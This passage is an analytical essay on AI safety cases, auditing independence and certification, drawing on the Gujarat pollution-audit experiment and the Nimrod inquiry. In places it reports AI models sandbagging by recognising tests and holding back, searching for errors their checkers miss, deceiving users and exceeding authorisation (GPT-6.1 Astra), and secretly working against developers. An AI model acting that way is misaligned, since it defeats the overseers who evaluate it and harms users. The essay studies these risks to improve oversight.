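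Only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical assessment. In general, the inventors had only worked through one example and got a plausible number. Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the techniques. They could not reproduce an example for two of the other three, so the lack of a counterexample for those two is only weak evidence in their favour.

A technique by Denney, Pai and Habli calculates confidence in a claim as the weighted average of confidence in the claims below it. In their example, confidence that a computation is correct is the average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that the program meets it. An average could mislead. If the proof is perfect and the specification is certainly wrong, equal weights give medium confidence that the computation is correct, even though the program will reliably do the wrong thing.

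Graydon and Holloway concluded that techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system may enter service. They worried that an impressive calculation would lead decision-makers to trust a number they shouldn't.

The demand for validation also applies to Barrett and colleagues' figures, even though the arithmetic behind them is simple. A 95% confidence rating is well calibrated if about 19 in 20 cases with that rating turn out to be right. By the failure-free rule, an assessor would have to follow 59 such cases and find none wrong to show with 95% confidence that the rating isn't too generous. Frontier AI doesn't have 59 completed cases with known outcomes, and if a claim concerns a very rare disaster, years without one are only weak evidence that the claim was right.

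Supporters of Assurance 2.0 rely less on the calculated number. In slides for NCC Group (2024), Bloomfield describes the calculation as a way to explore trade-offs. The verdict is instead a written statement in which an evaluator judges, from the case and other documents, whether the system is adequately safe. *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) discusses at length how much confidence a case provides. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers very hard to obtain, but thought that trying to obtain them improved the case. Having to defend a figure such as 99.3% will probably show a team where its case is weak.

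### Arguing that a model can't do something

The cyber argument is an inability argument, which concludes that the model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause the harm, even if it tries. Such a claim has to hold for the most determined attacker's best attempt, whereas a reliability claim such as "errs on fewer than 1 in 200 approaches" describes the average over normal use.

Suppose testers let a model try to break into a practice network 1,000 times, and it fails every time. They can claim with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3 in 1,000. An error rate that low would be respectable for an airline's refund agent, but if the model's true success rate were 3 in 1,000, a criminal who used it to make 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. The criminal may also have better tools than the testers.

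Mistakes in testing also do more damage to an inability claim. When the Princeton group's scaffold lacked a piece of software, the agent looked less reliable than it was, so a developer would want to find the fault. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the same fault would make the model look safer. The model would also look safer if it recognised the test and held back. The developer therefore has to show that the testing brought out the model's full abilities. Buhl and colleagues' 2024 proposal for frontier AI safety cases, one of the earliest, includes reports from outside teams who attack the system and a forecast of how much people will improve the model's abilities after release.

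The proposal also shows how hard it can be to estimate an operational profile. Its hypothetical model is available to anyone with a free online account, for almost any purpose. An airline can use last year's refund requests to estimate next year's, but a log of conversations with an old model shows little about what people will attempt with a more capable one. The most dangerous users may make up a tiny share of the log, or may wait for the new model.

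Buhl and colleagues' example limits the acceptable risk to a 1 in 10 million chance per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Testing that directly would take 30 million years without such an event. Their sketch instead has experts define "red lines", capabilities that a model would need in order to cause a catastrophe, and uses tests to show that the model doesn't cross them. The claim that the risk is within the limit then depends on whether the experts drew the lines in the right place. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that such a case would be sufficient, even for models of the near future. They also insist that a developer explain why following its own safety policy keeps the risk acceptable, rather than just show that it followed the policy.

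An inability argument stops working once a model has the capability. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that describes the model's "critical cybersecurity capabilities", so this argument can no longer be used for the model's cyber risks. Barrett and colleagues mention two alternatives: a control argument, that the model could cause harm but safeguards prevent it, and a trustworthiness argument, that the model could cause harm but won't. A control argument again needs miss rates and residual error rates, with the added difficulty that the model might look for the errors its checker misses.

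### What frontier safety cases omit

Advocates of safety cases for frontier AI often justify them by their use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification only makes sense if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods. They think work on frontier AI has borrowed the name and basic idea of safety cases but too little of the engineering behind them.

The largest omission from safety cases for frontier AI is risk assessment. Safety engineers identify and assess hazards, put controls in place, define an acceptable level of risk and monitor the risk that remains, then report this work in the safety case. Frontier cases tend to begin with a finished model and a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but their safety argument also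 covers the design decisions that enable the engine to survive. In an equivalent case for AI, the developer might explain how it changed the training to limit a model's knowledge of biological weapons, or why it chose an architecture whose reasoning people can follow.

Studies also find faults in the arguments themselves. In the cyber argument that Barrett and colleagues examined, the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why that evidence is enough. This is a serious gap, because tests of known attacks can't easily rule out unknown ones.

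They also dispute the suggestion that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for systems with limited capabilities. They think the opposite may be true, because if nobody fully understands a system, its safety depends more on whether staff report problems and managers listen. Cruise's dealings with regulators after its San Francisco crash show how much can depend on a company's conduct.

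Feakins and colleagues warn that without this groundwork, frontier safety cases could become "paper safety", a formality that approves a decision already made. They see a similar worry in the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's objection that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make developers think less clearly. Greenblatt argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

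Their criticism is convincing about what is missing, but it is less clear how much the missing parts would help, since Habli and colleagues found that most safety activities also lack evidence that they work. In hazard analysis, people at least look for problems before they write the conclusion, which is the best available answer to Leveson.

### Templates for a changing model

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) provides templates that developers can fill in and combine. It sorts claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, so that two companies that both claim "robustness" can at least tell whether they mean the same thing. Its reusable patterns address several problems that older safety cases rarely faced together.

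Developers discover a model's capabilities only after training it, so the list of hazards keeps changing. The model may also belong to a different company, which can update it without notice. Under a pattern for updates, the developer revises the safety case along with the system. The wider design also links claims to live measurements, so a claim can lose its support as soon as a measurement moves outside its limit.

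A task may also have no certain right answers to test a system against. Lee and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, the bids that companies submit for public contracts. A developer can instead argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces. But if the system and a human panel disagree on 10% of bids, the panel could be wrong about all of them or none, so the disagreement rate alone doesn't show which is better. Even if the two are equally good, the comparison supports "acceptably safe" only if the old procedure was acceptable, and often nobody ever certified it.

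A template should help developers avoid leaving out claims by accident, but it doesn't show whether the evidence is strong enough. Leveson's objection may apply even more strongly to templates, because empty boxes encourage people to find something to put in each.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that a team should submit a structured safety argument before it starts such training on a frontier model. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the argument, and each should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

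This answers part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism, because the argument has to exist before training is finished. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also tell developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. But they don't cover internal or public deployment.

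OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases as a new process and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which slowed its releases. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

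The two statements are compatible, since a company can require safety cases long before it knows how to write rigorous ones. But more detailed documents alone wouldn't close the gap with aviation. Confidence in aircraft also comes, in large part, from backup systems, a rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, decades of service records, and an authority that can refuse a certificate. OpenAI's reviewers can veto a run, but they work for the company that wants it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that outside assessors have begun work that OpenAI describes as "complementing our safety cases".

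OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than the previous model and tended to exceed what users had authorised. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated this as a normal product decision because the model would not have been good for users. A safety case faces a harder test when customers would like the model and only the safety argument is weak. Thezvi doubts that OpenAI's plan would be enough, but considers it far better than existing practice if the company carries it out in full.

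According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers across the industry should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, beginning with evidence that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one of the common metrics. Perplexity could help show when a model has reached a threshold, but the developer would still need to argue that its monitoring is good enough for that model, and somebody would have to decide what counts as "sufficient".

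## Independent review: experiments, accident reports and AI audits

If AI developers have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, as OpenAI proposes, someone must judge whether they have. The developer knows the system best but also gains most from a favourable judgement. An independent reviewer would avoid this conflict, but most reviewers depend on the developer in some way.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can refuse

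Suppose the shuttle's developer hires a laboratory to examine its safety case. The laboratory's engineers may be honest and competent, but the developer chose them, pays them, decides which test records they see and can keep their report secret. If they find a fault, the developer can put the shuttle on the road anyway.

Other kinds of reviewer differ from the hired laboratory on these points:

| | Regulator | Delegated reviewer | European notified body | Hired auditor |
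|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The FAA | A manufacturer's employee who acts for the FAA | A firm that assesses medical devices | An outside team that tests an AI model |
| Who pays | Mostly the public | The developer | The developer | Usually the developer |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The law | The developer, under the regulator's supervision | The developer, from a list of authorised bodies | The developer |
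| What gives access | Legal powers | A job inside the company | The law, once the developer applies | A contract |
| Who may publish | The regulator, within the limits of trade secrecy | The regulator | The body issues a certificate, but its full report usually stays confidential | Whoever the contract allows |
| Can the reviewer refuse approval? | Yes | Yes, on the regulator's behalf | Yes | No |

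Delegated reviewers have the best access because they work inside the company, but the company controls their careers. The panel that examined the 737 MAX saw signs of undue pressure on them. A notified body can refuse a certificate, but it competes with other notified bodies for customers. A regulator doesn't compete for customers, but it may have to rely on the developer's explanations if its staff know too little about the technology.

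Independence can also conflict with expertise. Robin Bloomfield, one of the two designers of Assurance 2.0, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that reviewers need expertise, so they have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they review.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether auditors report differently when the company they audit no longer chooses and pays them. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to send the state's pollution control board a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor.

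Under the system's formal safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

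Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to change the rules for a random half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

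Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at factories under the old rules. Auditors there had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but 56% of the repeat measurements were. Under the new rules, the two figures were about 67% and 62%, a gap of about five percentage points instead of 29.

Under the old rules, the false readings tended to fall just inside the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. The new rules reduced this bunching but did not end it.

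Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it reported more pollution under the new rules, so the result is not explained by the new scheme attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules, mostly because the dirtiest ones had reduced their emissions. Those factories had good reason to do so, since the board reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the factories.

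The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the factories got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. Without repeat measurements, a factory could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen. Without random assignment, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still get more work. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples, even a randomly assigned auditor would be tempted to invent them.

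### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. But the experiment shows that certified professionals may report differently when their pay and future work don't depend on the company they examine. It also shows that certificates and compulsory rotation may not be enough, because Gujarat already had both.

Repeating the measurements would suit a claim like "the shuttle errs on fewer than 1 in 200 approaches". A regulator could pick 20% of the test sites at random and send a second laboratory to repeat the tests there. If an auditor had invented the results for ten sites, there would be an 89% chance that the second laboratory would retest at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

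The method works less well for a claim like "this model does not deceive its users". Auditors and colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and compared the results with a legal limit. Without a shared test and threshold, two competent teams could examine the same AI model and disagree, with no way to tell which was wrong.

Random assignment also requires many auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 34 active audit firms in the second year, all able to do the same work. Freedman, the head of the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, and many of them specialise. A team that tests a model's knowledge of biology can't stand in for one that looks for deception.

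The main problem may also be different for evaluators of AI models, who often want more time and access than they get. The auditors in Gujarat had free access to the smokestacks and often didn't use it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, got four working days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, one fewer than it had agreed with OpenAI. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Central payment would not give SecureBio the other 16 days unless the payer could also make OpenAI delay the release.

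### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire, because they could not reach that part of the aircraft, which had no automatic extinguisher.

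The Nimrod's safety case listed the danger from the duct as hazard H73. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence prepared the case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave describes how each of them failed to ensure the hazard was addressed.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's team approved the work without reading the company's reports carefully, and later classed H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ also signed off the work, although its staff had not read any of the reports.

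Haddon-Cave found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. That record was weaker evidence than it looked. The manufacturer had fitted the permanent refuelling system in about 1989, so the aircraft had flown in that form for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began. In November 2004, while the team was still working on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The team could have treated the rupture as a defeater.

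Careful work was less likely because the ministry's logistics branch was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years, and the Nimrod team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without enough supervision.

QinetiQ was separate from the manufacturer and could have refused to sign, so more independence of that kind would not have solved the problem, but a check on QinetiQ's work might have. If somebody at the ministry had picked five hazards at random and asked QinetiQ to explain how BAE Systems had dealt with each, there would have been a 92% chance that at least one was still open (1 − 0.6⁵). Such a check, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, takes little work compared with the review itself.

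Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. He was judging one aircraft in hindsight, but he had strong grounds because the hazard was already on the list. The inquiry can't show how often independent advisers catch such mistakes, because the mistakes they catch don't lead to public inquiries.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, make them shorter and more relevant, and call them "risk cases". They would do this under an airworthiness authority independent of the people running the aircraft. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, and he particularly welcomed its decision to create the authority.

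### What the AI companies have agreed to

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the reports.

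The accord is voluntary. As the National Law Review points out, it doesn't specify who counts as independent, what the auditor has to test, or what the board must do about a serious finding. A company could hire an auditor of its choice, keep the report secret and still meet the accord's terms.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the work supports its commitments under the accord.

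| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are good enough | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
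| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

Thezvi says Goodfire is more like a contractor than a reviewer, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's task as assessing how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. In an assurance case, this kind of review examines the evidence for the side claim that the tests would have revealed a problem if there were one. A favourable report from Transluce would give more reason to trust OpenAI's test results, but it would not show that a particular model is safe.

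### Who controls the published report

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

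Apollo's terms are better than some earlier ones because the reader at least learns where something is missing. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain one of its open models for dangerous purposes. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. A reader of such an account can't tell whether it is favourable because the work was good or because the company objected to the unfavourable parts.

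*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable when publication would help an attacker. But if OpenAI released the model in the meantime, users would start relying on it before they learned of the problem.

### Access to people and messages

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Critics say the agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects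 that OpenAI also approves the members of the assessment teams in many cases.

OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

A clean report can be weaker evidence when the company chooses which employees the assessor interviews. Suppose three of the 100 people who worked on a model know about a serious problem. An assessor who interviews 20 of them at random has about an even chance of reaching at least one of the three. If the company picks the 20, the chance may be close to zero. Even if nobody intends to hide anything, a manager will naturally suggest the people who know the official results best.

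The assessors also have no mandate to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the main task of an embedded evaluator. Such a check would have been useful at Cruise, where the vehicle's behaviour was only part of the problem. Still, outsiders with limited access can find faults. In a pilot in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

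Anthropic announced its own arrangement in mid-September. Evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, which is more than OpenAI's assessors have. But NPR reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, so a critical report could hurt Accenture's own sales. The press releases about the arrangement do not mention this conflict of interest.

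METR has weaker ties of the same kind. It discloses them, which lets readers take them into account but doesn't remove them. AI companies don't pay METR, but they let it use their models for free. METR acknowledges that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people who work at them.

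### What a certificate covers

None of the embedded assessors issues a certificate. Companies that want one can go to a body such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), which launched three AI assessment schemes in October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what each covers.

One scheme tests a finished application built on a language model, such as a chatbot, including the company's own data and instructions. The company receives an evaluation that covers, among other things, how often the answers are correct and consistent with the facts. This evaluation comes closest to the reliability measurements in an assurance case, but the company would still have to show that the test questions match the operational profile.

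Another scheme assesses how well a company manages the risks of a particular product, and leads to a certificate and a BSI mark. The mark means that the company has an adequate process for finding and controlling the product's risks, though a buyer could easily take it to mean that the product rarely fails. A company can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that covers how the whole organisation manages AI.

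The remaining scheme prepares makers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, for the EU AI Act. The Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to check that they meet its requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Most makers may do this themselves, but high-risk biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the maker has fully applied the official European standards. The notified body examines the technical documents and the maker's quality management, and may also look at the data and the model. BSI is not yet a notified body under the Act, so its biometric scheme can't provide the formal certificate.

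The EU has postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometrics. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it has postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act sets no general limit on errors. Makers must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, so the notified body has to judge what is appropriate for each use.

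For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice, which sets out when developers should bring in independent assessors. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require developers to use them.

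| Arrangement | Status | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic | Private agreements | Nothing |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | Nothing |
| BSI test of language-model applications | Voluntary | Nothing, but the customer gets a report on the product's performance |
| BSI risk-management assessment | Voluntary | The process for managing one product's risks |
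| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | The organisation's management process |
| Notified body under the EU AI Act | Compulsory for some biometric systems from December 2027 | A product, after a check of its maker's quality management |

### Should verifiers compete?

Fathom wants governments to license independent verification organisations. A government would set the safety outcomes, and licensed verifiers would work out how to test for them. Developers who chose to take part would get partial protection from lawsuits if a verifier certified them. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system in 2023, in which private regulators could also penalise developers.

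This arrangement is attractive because AI testing methods go out of date quickly. A legislature would struggle to keep detailed tests current, but specialist organisations could improve their methods without waiting for a new law. A licensed verifier would also have a power that OpenAI's assessors lack, because a developer that failed the assessment would lose the legal protection.

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that competition among auditors would lower standards. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans, and if an agency's employee thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but the penalties came about a decade later and were never large enough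 to threaten their survival. An agency that insisted on strict ratings would have lost its customers long before then.

Scholl expects AI verifiers to compete by doing the minimum the government allows, as quickly and cheaply as possible. Customers often restrain this kind of competition because they want a safe product. But some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient verifier, since much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on other people.

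The Gujarat experiment supports his diagnosis. Letting developers choose their verifier can lead to unsafe models being certified even if every verifier is honest. If each of five verifiers has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe model by mistake, and their mistakes are independent, a developer that tries all five has a 41% chance of getting the model certified. The EU AI Act limits this by requiring an applicant to declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body. A licensing law for verifiers could include the same rule, but the rule would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient verifier first.

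*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would select and pay assessors, so that developers no longer choose their own. Leading AI companies would each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The plan is modelled on TÜV, the German inspection organisation, which began when more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. The plan includes the central payment used in the Gujarat experiment but not the repeat measurements, so the fund would still need a way to check whether its assessors had done the work.

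Scholl objects that assigning verifiers at random would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. But Gujarat's auditors had a reason to do better than their rivals in the second year, when their pay depended on their accuracy. A government could similarly give verifiers copies of a model with planted faults and pay more to those who found them. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever pays the inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, this would have the same weakness as testing a checker with planted errors, because verifiers who found the planted faults might still miss those produced by training.
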